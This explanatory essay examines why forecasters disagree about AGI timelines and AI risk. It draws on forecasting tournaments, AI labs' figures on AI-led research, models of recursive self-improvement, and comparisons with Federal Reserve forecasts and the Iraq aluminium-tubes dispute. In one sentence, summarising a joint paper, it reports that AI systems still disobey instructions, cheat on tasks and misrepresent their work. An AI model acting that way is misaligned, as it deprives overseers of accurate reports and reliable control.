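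The questions that mattered most to the worried group were also different from the sceptics'. The worried group cared most about alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, while the sceptics cared more about lethal new technologies and real examples of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many of the usual measures of AI progress mattered surprisingly little to either group. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect trusted peers to do so only when something important has been discovered, but people may also simply defer to them.

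### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that much of the disagreement came from the participants' general worldviews. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes human extinction within a lifetime very unlikely. The worried group started from the history of other animals, many of which died out when a more intelligent species (ours) arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptics wanted to see the danger demonstrated. In terms of the earlier model, the two groups had different priors and also weighted the same evidence differently.

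The study was more about danger than timelines, but it found that the two groups agreed closely about what AI would be able to do by 2100 and disagreed widely about when it would take over. Both were confident that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by then, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. But when the researchers asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

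Participants in both studies exchanged arguments and public facts, and they had been chosen because they disagreed. The DeepMind specialist answered questions, but nobody shared secrets from a lab. The results therefore show that more discussion needn't bring people's views closer when each side already knows most of what the other knows. They don't show how new facts would affect the disagreement.

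Scientists who run experiments with their opponents report somewhat more change in beliefs. In a survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2026), about 34% of researchers who had taken part in such projects said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and about 41% said it was complicated. These are self-reports of open-mindedness, so the true share of projects that shifted someone's beliefs may be lower. But several respondents said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, which usually takes new data rather than more debate about old data.

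### Events haven't settled it either

Sharing arguments may not bring forecasters to agree, and the outcomes known so far don't show which group to believe. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

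Both groups underestimated AI progress. The Institute looked at three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that result a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

The experts did better there, but it would be risky to conclude that they are also right about the long term. Progress in mathematics and on language tests comes from many of the same advances, so the four questions are closer to one or two independent tests. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so, which suggests that some experts expected fast progress in everything they were asked about. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their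 views of long-term risk.

Individual forecasters from both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about slow changes or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, a larger gain than came from choosing one group's forecasts over the other's.

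More of the questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. This is an odd way to define AGI, but everyone will be able to look up the answer.

### Two forecasters with one model

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland share more information than the participants in either study did. Both belong to the AI Futures Project and forecast with the same data and mathematical model. Yet in April 2026 they gave median arrival dates two years apart for an automated coder, an AI system that could replace a leading lab's entire programming staff. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030.

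Using the same model doesn't remove disagreements about its inputs. Their model extends the trend in METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that AI can complete. The date it forecasts depends heavily on how quickly the horizon doubles, how long a horizon an automated coder would need, and whether the doublings will speed up, slow down or stay regular.

The data are most informative about how quickly the horizon is doubling now, and they leave little room for disagreement about that rate. The group's update for the first quarter of 2026 puts the recent doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. Mid-2028 was about 27 months away in April 2026. If Kokotajlo used 4 months and Lifland used 4.5, the same number of doublings would take Lifland about 30 months, which would explain three months of their two-year gap.

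The rest has to come from judgements the data don't settle. One is how long a horizon an automated coder needs. At 4.5 months per doubling, the remaining 21 months allow for between four and five extra doublings, so if this judgement explained all of them, Lifland would have to require a horizon over 20 times as long as Kokotajlo's. A difference that large isn't absurd, since one person could think a system that handles month-long tasks is good enough to replace programmers, while another could insist on tasks that take years because working on large programs requires remembering why they were built as they were.

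A much smaller disagreement about the shape of the trend would have nearly the same effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that one forecaster starts with a doubling time of 4 months and expects each doubling to take 10% less time than the one before. That forecaster would expect nearly 11 doublings by mid-2028. Another who expects a steady doubling time of 4.5 months would not expect that many until the spring of 2030. Forecasters may also adjust the model's result for things it leaves out, and they can disagree about those adjustments too.

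Private information could help with some of this. A lab that had seen its models speed up work on their successors would know something about whether doubling times were getting shorter. Another lab might have tried to hand a whole project to an AI and learned how long a time horizon the AI needed. Kokotajlo left OpenAI too long ago to have learned either of these things there.

The two-year gap doesn't prove that sharing data achieves little. Counted from April 2026, Lifland's expected wait was a little under twice as long as Kokotajlo's, whereas Hassabis's at Davos was five times as long as Amodei's. But people who choose to build a model together probably thought alike to begin with, so we can't conclude that the shared data kept them close.

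### When labs publish their own figures

In 2026 the labs began to reveal how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of its approved code in May. In September it reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. OpenAI announced the same month that it had met its target of a research intern, meaning a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

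Outsiders had been asking for facts like these, but once the figures were published, people drew very different conclusions from them. If private information had caused their disagreement, publishing it should have brought their views closer together.

Amodei wrote in September that AI had started to improve itself across the industry, and he has spoken of "drastically faster" progress. But his company was more cautious in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, which reported no sustained twofold acceleration. The technology writer Ramez Naam asked in an essay where the intelligence explosion was, and he interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

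Amodei and the system card may not contradict each other. Suppose AI does 26% of a lab's work instantly and the rest takes as long as before. The lab then finishes in 74% of the time, which makes it about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to take over half the work to double the lab's speed. So 26% can be an astonishing rise in six months and still fall well short of doubling the pace of research. The actual gain could be larger because AI also helps with tasks that people lead, or smaller because its own tasks take time and need checking.

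The percentage of tasks led by AI could even rise without saving anyone any work. Suppose a lab does 100 tasks a week, one of them led by AI, and then adds 34 small AI-led experiments that nobody would have bothered with before. AI now leads 35 of 134 tasks, or 26%, but the researchers are as busy as they were. Research speeds up if the extra experiments find something useful; otherwise the lab has just used more electricity. An employee would know which kind of task had multiplied, but someone who sees only the percentage can't tell.

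Anthropic acknowledged that it also used its own models to rate the work. The figure may still be right, but the ratings are another thing outsiders must take on trust, though insiders could check them by reading a sample of the tasks. Staff have access to much more than a published summary, which answers a question the company chose and leaves out the failures, the arguments over individual cases and the other numbers the company could have picked.

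### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Much of the argument is about whether AI now contributes enough to research to keep progress accelerating. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to work this out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by asking when progress would speed up by itself even if labs stopped adding staff and computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Tom Cunningham works at METR, and most of the others are university economists.

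They reason from past trends. AI algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year, so the same result takes a third of the computing power. Labs' research effort has also roughly tripled each year, so each doubling of efficiency has required about a doubling of effort. For progress to accelerate without more people or chips, better algorithms would have to make AI useful enough to supply that extra effort itself.

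They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, on which doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. The condition is then

return to research × research gain per index point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of effort, both in logarithms, which is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. The 6.5 is the number of index points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e, about 2.7. So each point must raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the gain at about 9%, based on what engineers report about their own productivity since coding agents appeared. The left-hand side is therefore about 0.6, below the required 1. Each doubling of efficiency raises research productivity by roughly half, but meeting the condition would require research productivity to double as well.

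On this estimate the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though the group thinks it is getting stronger. But the answer depends on how fast efficiency and research effort are growing, which the labs know and outsiders have to guess. One published estimate, which counts every part of the process, has efficiency growing tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that figure, the same formula gives a return to research of about 2.1 and a left-hand side of about 1.2, so the loop would already be sustaining itself. However, OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models grew 100-fold in six months. If that means research effort is also growing much faster than threefold, the left-hand side falls back below 1.

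The 9% is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues mention a METR survey in which technical workers said AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's own figure of roughly four times for Mythos Preview. If models had gained ten index points over the period in question, a doubling of productivity would mean a gain of about 7% per point, and a fourfold increase would mean about 15%, which is right at the threshold. Whether someone thinks AI has begun to improve itself could therefore depend on which figure they believe.

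A lab could also accelerate without the rest of the world noticing. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad abilities that matter to the economy. AI might improve very quickly at tasks whose answers a computer can check, including much of programming and mathematics, and slowly at everything else. Amodei could then be right about what is happening inside Anthropic while Hassabis is also right that physics and chemistry will take longer.

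In any case, the visible speed of progress is a poor guide to whether AI research has become self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which this happens once each improvement produces enough further improvement to more than offset the growing difficulty of the work. A lab could pass that point before anyone saw progress speed up. It could also progress very rapidly without reaching it, for instance by buying more chips. So neither the absence of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic nor a year of very impressive progress can settle whether Amodei is right.

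Publishing the figures narrowed one part of the dispute. A year earlier, people could still argue about whether AI did any serious research inside the labs. Now they mostly argue about what that work is worth. It is harder to tell whether their dates for AGI have moved closer together, since nobody seems to have asked the same forecasters for dates just before and just after publication. Hassabis brought his date forward in October, but he had already been moving it earlier for months.

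### What insiders and outsiders could sign together

Perhaps the most encouraging result comes from a jointly written paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, as well as academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI. They define an intelligence explosion as AI speeding up its own development so much that years of progress take months or less.

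They agreed on a good deal. They think AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. They accept that the gains so far haven't reached the level needed for an explosion, citing Cunningham and colleagues, but expect newer systems to be getting close. They also agree that AI still disobeys instructions, cheats on tasks and misrepresents its work. (They repeat Anthropic's rise from 1% to 26%, though they date the start to March instead of February.)

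A joint paper hides disagreement as well as recording agreement. The group gives no shared probability of an intelligence explosion and no date for AGI. The closest it comes to a forecast is that "some tentative extrapolations" have AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028. Someone who expected that in 2027 could sign the sentence as comfortably as someone who expected it in 2033. People who thought the whole idea was silly presumably wouldn't have joined. Still, employees of rival labs and independent academics agreed on which facts were missing, which the sceptics and worried people of 2023 found very difficult.

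The most important missing fact is the value of the return to research effort, called r. Once AI did all the research, better AI would mean more and better researchers, but further discoveries would also become harder to find. If r is above 1, the gain in researchers outweighs the added difficulty and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress gradually slows.

Estimates of r from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, but their 90% ranges are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and two of the three include values too low for an explosion. Chan and colleagues work through a case with r at about 1.4. Training efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months, and in their case each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

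If r is 0.8 in the same calculation, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, and the nine doublings take a little over six years. Changing r alone therefore changes the total by nearly five years.

Better data could reduce that difference. Chan and colleagues say that to estimate r, researchers need to know how companies divide their research spending between people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI that does research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these. They also want to know how quickly algorithms are improving inside the labs and what share of technical advances AI produces. Some of their other requests would take little effort. For example, a lab could ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

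Private records might help most on the question of computing power. Chan and colleagues think the limited evidence rules out an explosion driven by software alone if labs have to test new ideas in ever larger experiments as their models grow, but not if small experiments remain a good guide to large models. "We need more data to settle this question," they write. A frontier lab has run thousands of experiments of different sizes and knows which of the small ones were misleading.

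The group wants governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures in a standard form to officials and independent auditors. The figures wouldn't have to be made public, so a company could share more than it would in a blog post. A standard form could also make the figures comparable, which they aren't when Anthropic counts the work Claude leads and OpenAI uses its own definition of an intern.

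The best reason to think private information could still settle part of the dispute is that the labs' spending records and old experiments bear directly on Amodei and Hassabis's disagreement about self-improving AI. Other parts would remain. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate, and a lab can't find the answer in its records because nobody has automated those tasks yet. Hassabis also couldn't learn how long it takes to test a new idea in chemistry from a complete account of Anthropic's computing budget.

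## Central bankers, forecasters and intelligence analysts who saw the same data

Inflation forecasts, unlike forecasts of AGI, can be checked every few months. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), is a useful comparison for the AI labs because it keeps its best forecasts secret. Before each meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, the Fed's staff write a detailed forecast known as the Greenbook. Committee members see it immediately, but the Fed doesn't publish it for at least five years. Researchers can therefore use old Greenbooks to check whether the confidential forecasts were more accurate than public ones, and whether the people who saw them agreed.

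### Did the Fed know more?

Romer and Romer concluded in *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (2000) that the Fed knew a good deal about future inflation that commercial forecasters didn't. In the 1996 working paper version, *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, they compared the Fed's Greenbook forecasts from 1965 to 1991 with those of one large firm and two surveys of professionals.

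They tested whether the gap between the two forecasts predicted the commercial forecaster's error. Suppose a firm expected 5% inflation and the Greenbook said 4%. A coefficient of 0 on the gap would mean that the Greenbook was no help, and a coefficient of 1 would mean that inflation turned out, on average, to be 4%. For forecasts beyond the current quarter, the coefficients were mostly between 1 and 1.5, so someone who had both forecasts should have ignored the firm's.

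The Fed's private Greenbook forecast was probably based mostly on public facts. Staff received official statistics at most a few days early, and the Greenbook kept its advantage even over commercial forecasts made a month later. Inside knowledge of the committee's plans can't easily explain the advantage either, because interest rates take at least three or four quarters to affect inflation, and the Greenbook was already better at forecasting inflation one or two quarters ahead. Romer and Romer thought the staff were better at interpreting information, since the Fed spent far more on forecasting than any firm. An AI lab has facts that no outsider could work out, but some of its advantage may come from employing hundreds of people who think about AI all day.

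The Fed's advantage later shrank. *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation* (D'Agostino and Whelan, 2008) extended the comparison to the end of 2001 and found that from 1992 the Fed was more accurate than commercial forecasters only about inflation, and only at very short horizons. Both the Fed and the commercial forecasters also lost much of their lead over naive rules. One possible reason is that inflation and growth had become so steady that experts had less to predict.

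Outsiders could learn something from the Fed's actions. When it raised its target interest rate by one percentage point, commercial forecasters raised their inflation forecasts by 0.1 to 0.2 points, slightly less than the Greenbook would have justified. People who watch AI labs' spending on data centres make the same kind of inference, although Zuckerberg's bet at Meta shows that a lab can spend heavily before it has the relevant evidence.

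### Policymakers who had the forecast

Committee members should have been able to beat their staff. They read the Greenbook before submitting their own forecasts, could revise them after the meeting, and ended up with about two weeks' more data. Romer and Romer (2007), in *The FOMC versus the Staff*, checked whether they did, using the forecasts that members made twice a year from 1979 to 2001. They took the midpoint of the members' forecasts, usually without the most extreme ones, and estimated

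outcome = a + b × staff forecast + c × committee forecast

If the members added useful information, c should be positive.

| Forecast of | Weight on the staff (b) | Weight on the committee (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1.10 | −0.10 |
| Unemployment | 0.97 | −0.03 |
| Economic growth | 0.25 | 0.63 |

For inflation and unemployment, the best combined forecast gave almost no weight to the committee's forecasts. The growth estimates were too imprecise to favour either the committee or the staff. The inflation result is also somewhat uncertain, since a 95% confidence interval for the committee's weight would run from about −0.8 to 0.6. The committee may also have improved, since its growth forecasts were clearly useful in the second half of the period, with a weight of 1.74 against −0.81 for the staff's.

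Members acted on their own views anyway. In February 1991, one member after another called the Greenbook too optimistic about growth, and the chairman, Alan Greenspan, thought its inflation forecast was too high, partly because of what he had heard from companies. The committee then set interest rates lower than it usually did for such a staff forecast. Over the whole period, when the committee's inflation forecast was a percentage point above the staff's, the interest-rate decision was about 0.3 points higher than usual, though this estimate was only marginally significant.

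The head of an AI lab is in a similar position when he adjusts his researchers' forecast of when AGI will arrive. He knows everything they told him and more, but his predicted date could still be less accurate than theirs.

### A lifetime of inflation

Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2020), in *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, offer an explanation for why members departed from a good forecast that they had all read. For each member, they calculated the forecast that the person would make by extrapolating from the inflation of their own lifetime, with more weight on recent years. Younger members react more strongly to a burst of inflation because they have fewer other years to compare it with. Malmendier and colleagues took the weighting from an earlier study of ordinary households, so they couldn't adjust it to fit the committee. They then assumed that

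member's forecast = φ × experience-based forecast + (1 − φ) × staff forecast

Using members' individual forecasts from 1992 to 2004, Malmendier and colleagues estimated φ, the weight members gave their own experience, at 0.37, with a standard error of 0.10. If the Greenbook forecast was 3% inflation and a member's experience implied 5%, the member would forecast about 3.7%, which is the weighted average from the earlier model of spread with 63% of the weight on shared evidence. Households in the earlier study gave their own experience a weight of 0.67, but the researchers consider the two estimates broadly similar given their uncertainty. Experience influenced members with a doctorate in economics about as strongly as it did the rest.

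The 37% weight on experience-based forecasts helps explain the committee's departures from the staff more than members' disagreements with each other. Members had lived through much the same history, so at a typical meeting between 1951 and 2014 their experience-based forecasts had a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. Multiplied by 0.37, that is about 0.04 points in their actual forecasts. The effect could be much larger after a shock. Around 1980 the youngest or oldest member's experience-based forecast could differ from the median-age member's by as much as 1.5 points, which would put their actual forecasts more than half a point apart. When Malmendier and colleagues compared only members at the same meeting, the estimate of φ roughly doubled but became much less precise.

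The effect also appears in votes over a longer period, from 1951 to 2014. A member whose experience-based forecast was 0.1 points higher was 1.2 percentage points more likely to dissent in favour of tighter policy. That is an increase of nearly a third, since such dissents made up only about 4% of votes.

Henry Wallich had the most unusual experience of the members. He was born in Germany in 1914 and lived through the hyperinflation of the early 1920s. As a Fed governor he dissented 27 times, more than anyone else in its history, and nearly always for tighter policy. Romer and Romer quote him telling the committee in July 1979, "I continue to think that we may be underestimating inflation." US inflation kept rising into 1980, so his experience may have helped him judge correctly on that occasion.

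Members might also forecast high inflation because they particularly dislike it and want colleagues to worry about it. The Fed keeps individual forecasts secret for ten years, which reduces the incentive to posture, but Malmendier and colleagues accept that they can't completely separate members' beliefs from their preferences. It would be equally hard to tell how much of Karpathy's caution about AGI comes from his years of waiting for self-driving cars at Tesla.

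### Near and distant disagreements

Most people's past experience is harder to measure than a central banker's exposure to inflation. The alternative is to compare disagreement at different forecast horizons, as Patton and Timmermann did. They used forecasts of US growth and inflation for each year from 1991 to 2008, by about 26 forecasters at a time. The standard deviation of the inflation forecasts fell from 0.44 percentage points 24 months before the end of the forecast year to 0.32 at 12 months and 0.08 at one month.

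Such wide disagreement at 24 months points to differing priors rather than private news. For growth forecasts, a model without private news fitted the data almost as well as one with it, while a model in which everyone had the same prior failed at all but the shortest horizons. Forecasters also tended to keep their relative positions. Of those in the most optimistic third about growth over the coming year, 63% were in that third again a year later, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

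The inflation results are less clear. The standard error of the estimated effect of private news was nearly 30 times the estimate, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. Forecasters also disagreed about inflation over the next few months more than the model could explain, which Patton and Timmermann call a puzzle.

Ahn and Farmer (2025), in *Disagreement About the Term Structure of Inflation Expectations*, bring more data to the question. They used a quarterly survey of professional forecasters from late 1991 to early 2025 and described each person's forecasts by a long-run level and a path from current inflation to that level. They then split both into three parts:

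forecast factor = personal constant + personal response × shared factor + remainder

They interpret the constant as the person's long-term belief, the middle term as their response to public information, and the remainder as private information. Because people respond differently, the same news can increase their disagreement. If the shared factor rises by one unit, a forecaster with a response of 0.6 raises her long-run forecast by 0.6 percentage points, while one with a response of 0.1 raises hers by only 0.1 points. Most of the estimated responses for the long-run level were between 0 and 0.6.

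| | Main source of disagreement about the near future | Main source of disagreement about the distant future |
|---|---|---|
| Normal times | Private information | Long-term beliefs |
| Recessions and very uncertain periods | Different responses to public information | Different responses to public information |

Ahn and Farmer's finding about the distant future in normal times agrees with Patton and Timmermann's, but the one about the near future seems to conflict with theirs, since Patton and Timmermann found no clear evidence that private news mattered. But the two studies may measure different things. In Ahn and Farmer's model, private information is whatever remains after accounting for a person's usual view and reaction to shared news, so it could include a hunch or a careless calculation as well as a real secret.

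Forecasters also disagree more in bad times. Dovern, Fritsche and Slacalek (2009), in *Disagreement Among Forecasters in G7 Countries*, found that the spread of forecasts for growth, unemployment and similar measures rose by about 40% in recessions. Patton and Timmermann attribute the rise in disagreement about growth to forecasters relying more on their priors. Ahn and Farmer, who study inflation, think forecasters react differently to the same news. In spring 2022, when inflation was surging, disagreement about the current quarter was about three times as large as in 2007.

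If AI forecasters behave similarly, shared news may divide them most when AI is changing fastest. Better communication could still reduce some of that disagreement. Ahn and Farmer found that the Fed's responses to news reduced the disagreement that came from public information, but not the disagreement that came from private information or long-term beliefs. Similarly, a lab might settle arguments about its research figures by explaining them clearly, without changing anyone's view of the 2040s.

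### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In 2001 American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes, and they obtained samples from a shipment stopped in Jordan. The CIA and centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy both knew the tubes' alloy and dimensions. The CIA concluded that the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium for nuclear weapons, while the specialists thought they were casings for small artillery rockets.

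| What both sides knew | The case for centrifuges | The case for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| The alloy was very strong | A rotor must survive spinning at enormous speed | Iraq had used the same alloy in its 81-millimetre rockets |
| The specifications were very precise | A disposable rocket doesn't need such precision | Engineers may have wanted a more accurate rocket |
| The walls were about 3.3 millimetres thick | Iraq could have adapted the tubes | The walls were far too thick for a good rotor |

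In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint judgement, presented the CIA's interpretation as the majority view and recorded the dissents. International inspectors reported in March 2003 that they had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except rockets. American investigators reached much the same conclusion after the invasion.

The agencies weren't quite equally informed, even about objects they had all examined. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report, the CIA hired contractors to test the tubes without consulting the Department of Energy, and an analyst explained that the agency was paying for the tests and had things it wanted to prove. The Army's rocket specialists sided with the CIA. The ordinary fact that an American rocket was made from the same alloy to similar tolerances would have been more useful to them than another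 secret shipment of tubes, and in 2005 a presidential commission criticised them for overlooking that rocket.

The Department of Energy correctly doubted that Iraq's aluminium tubes were meant for centrifuges, but on other evidence it wrongly agreed with the majority that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted both claims. An outsider who counted agencies would have got both questions wrong, partly because few of the agencies in the majority had centrifuge specialists.

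### Superforecasters and classified information

A popular claim is that amateurs who rely on newspapers forecast better than professional intelligence analysts. In 2013 the columnist David Ignatius reported in the Washington Post that superforecasters, the best performers in the Good Judgment Project, had done about 30% better than analysts who could read intercepts and other secret material. The project was a team in a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community funded.

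In a 2015 paper, *Assessing the Accuracy of Geopolitical Forecasts from the US Intelligence Community's Prediction Market*, Goldstein, Hartman and colleagues compared the Good Judgment Project with a classified market where people with security clearances traded forecasts. The project's best method of combining forecasts was more accurate than the market.

But the method of combining forecasts may explain much of the project's advantage. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each has separate evidence that raises their probability to 70%. The average of their forecasts is 70%, but someone with both pieces of evidence should be at about 84%. The project's algorithm corrected for this by moving the average further from 50%, and it gave more weight to people with good records. A market with few active traders, as the classified one seems to have been, may do both badly. In a 2022 review,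 Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research noted that when the project's forecasters also used a prediction market, they did only about as well as the intelligence community's forecasters.

This rules out the 30% claim as a measure of individual skill. But the two markets tied, so people with access to secrets did no better than people without it when both groups used a similar method. However, clearance to see secrets doesn't mean a trader had read the relevant ones, and many of the traders may have known little about the country in question. The questions also had to suit public forecasters and have answers that the public could check. Secrets might matter far more for a question such as where a government has hidden its missiles. A lab employee who forecasts her own team's next model has probably read the relevant secrets, so the result is weaker evidence about her than about an employee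 in another department.

### Bias, information and noise

Someone with less information can still forecast better, because information is only one part of accuracy. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, used the tournament's data to separate three parts. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is how closely a person's forecasts follow the things that determine the outcome. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome, such as the effect of a good mood or of the last article the person read.

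A simplified version for numerical forecasts is

average squared error = bias² + variance of the noise + variance of what the forecaster doesn't know

Suppose Ana's dates are one year too early on average, her noise has a standard deviation of two years, and the things she doesn't know add a standard deviation of three. Her average squared error is 1 + 4 + 9, or 14. A secret that removes a third of the last term reduces the total to 11. She could get the same reduction without any secrets by averaging four independent attempts at the forecast, which would halve the standard deviation of her noise.

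Satopää and colleagues looked at three ways the tournament improved forecasts: training people in probability, putting them in teams, and grouping the best performers as superforecasters. Roughly half of the improvement came from less noise, and the rest about equally from less bias and more information. So a superforecaster may beat a better-informed analyst partly by being more consistent.

Noise could also explain some of the disagreement among insiders who know the same secret. Researchers could measure it by asking the same insiders the same question twice, a few days apart, when nothing important has happened in between.

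### How AGI differs from inflation

Fed policymakers, like colleagues at an AI lab, share confidential material and interpret it with different models of the world. But Fed policymakers get regular feedback. A Fed economist who predicts inflation badly finds out within months and can look for the mistake before the next forecast. Romer and Romer needed about two decades of such results to estimate how much weight the committee's forecasts deserved. AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can make a similar estimate for Amodei's or Hassabis's forecasts of it.

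Experience strongly influenced even people who received regular feedback, so it could easily have more influence on people who don't. The comparison might also understate the influence of private information in AI. A Greenbook usually contained a slightly better estimate of something that everyone was already watching. An AI lab could one day have a system that does its researchers' jobs, and seeing it might overwhelm priors that a staff forecast would barely change.

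Inflation forecasters also have a sensible long-run figure to use as a default. Most of those in Ahn and Farmer's study expected long-run inflation of between 2% and 2.5%, close to the Fed's 2% target. AGI forecasters have no such target or official measure of what they are forecasting. The Fed committee twice changed the price index it forecast between 1979 and 2001, but Romer and Romer could still look up the matching inflation figure for each forecast.

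The tubes are a closer parallel to disputes about what AI can do now. Iraq had bought them for one purpose or the other, and investigators could find out which. Two employees who disagree about whether a model speeds up research can likewise time a project with and without it, but they can't run a test like that to find out when AGI will arrive.
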